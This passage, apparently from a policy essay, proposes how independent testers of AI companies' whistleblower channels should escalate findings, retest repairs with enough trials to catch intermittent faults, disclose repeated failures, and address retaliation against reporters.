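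A dead link takes an hour to fix, but if a report reached the executive it accused, the routing rules are wrong, and the company should check where earlier complaints about that person went. The tester should report directly to the board committee as well as to the managers who run the channel. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious findings first to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board if the response is inadequate. When the finding is about a reporting channel, that employee could be the person with the most to lose from it.

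Someone other than the team that made the repair should then test the channel again. One successful test is enough if the fault was a disconnected phone line. If the fault loses one report in five, a single test would succeed 80% of the time even without a repair. Testers would need 14 successes in a row to be about 95% sure of catching a fault that persisted. Open checks can provide most of these tests within a day or two.

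If the same route fails twice in a year, or the company misses its own repair deadline, the tester should be free to say so publicly without waiting for the next report. Where the law requires the channel, as SB 53 does for large developers, the tester's contract should also let it report to the attorney general.

Poor survey results or a suspicious pattern of departures need a different response, because the channel may have no faulty part to replace. The board committee could have an outsider review each reporter's dismissal or missed promotion, and restore what the reporter lost if the review finds retaliation. With the reporter's consent, the committee should tell staff that it has done so, and the next survey will show whether they believe it.
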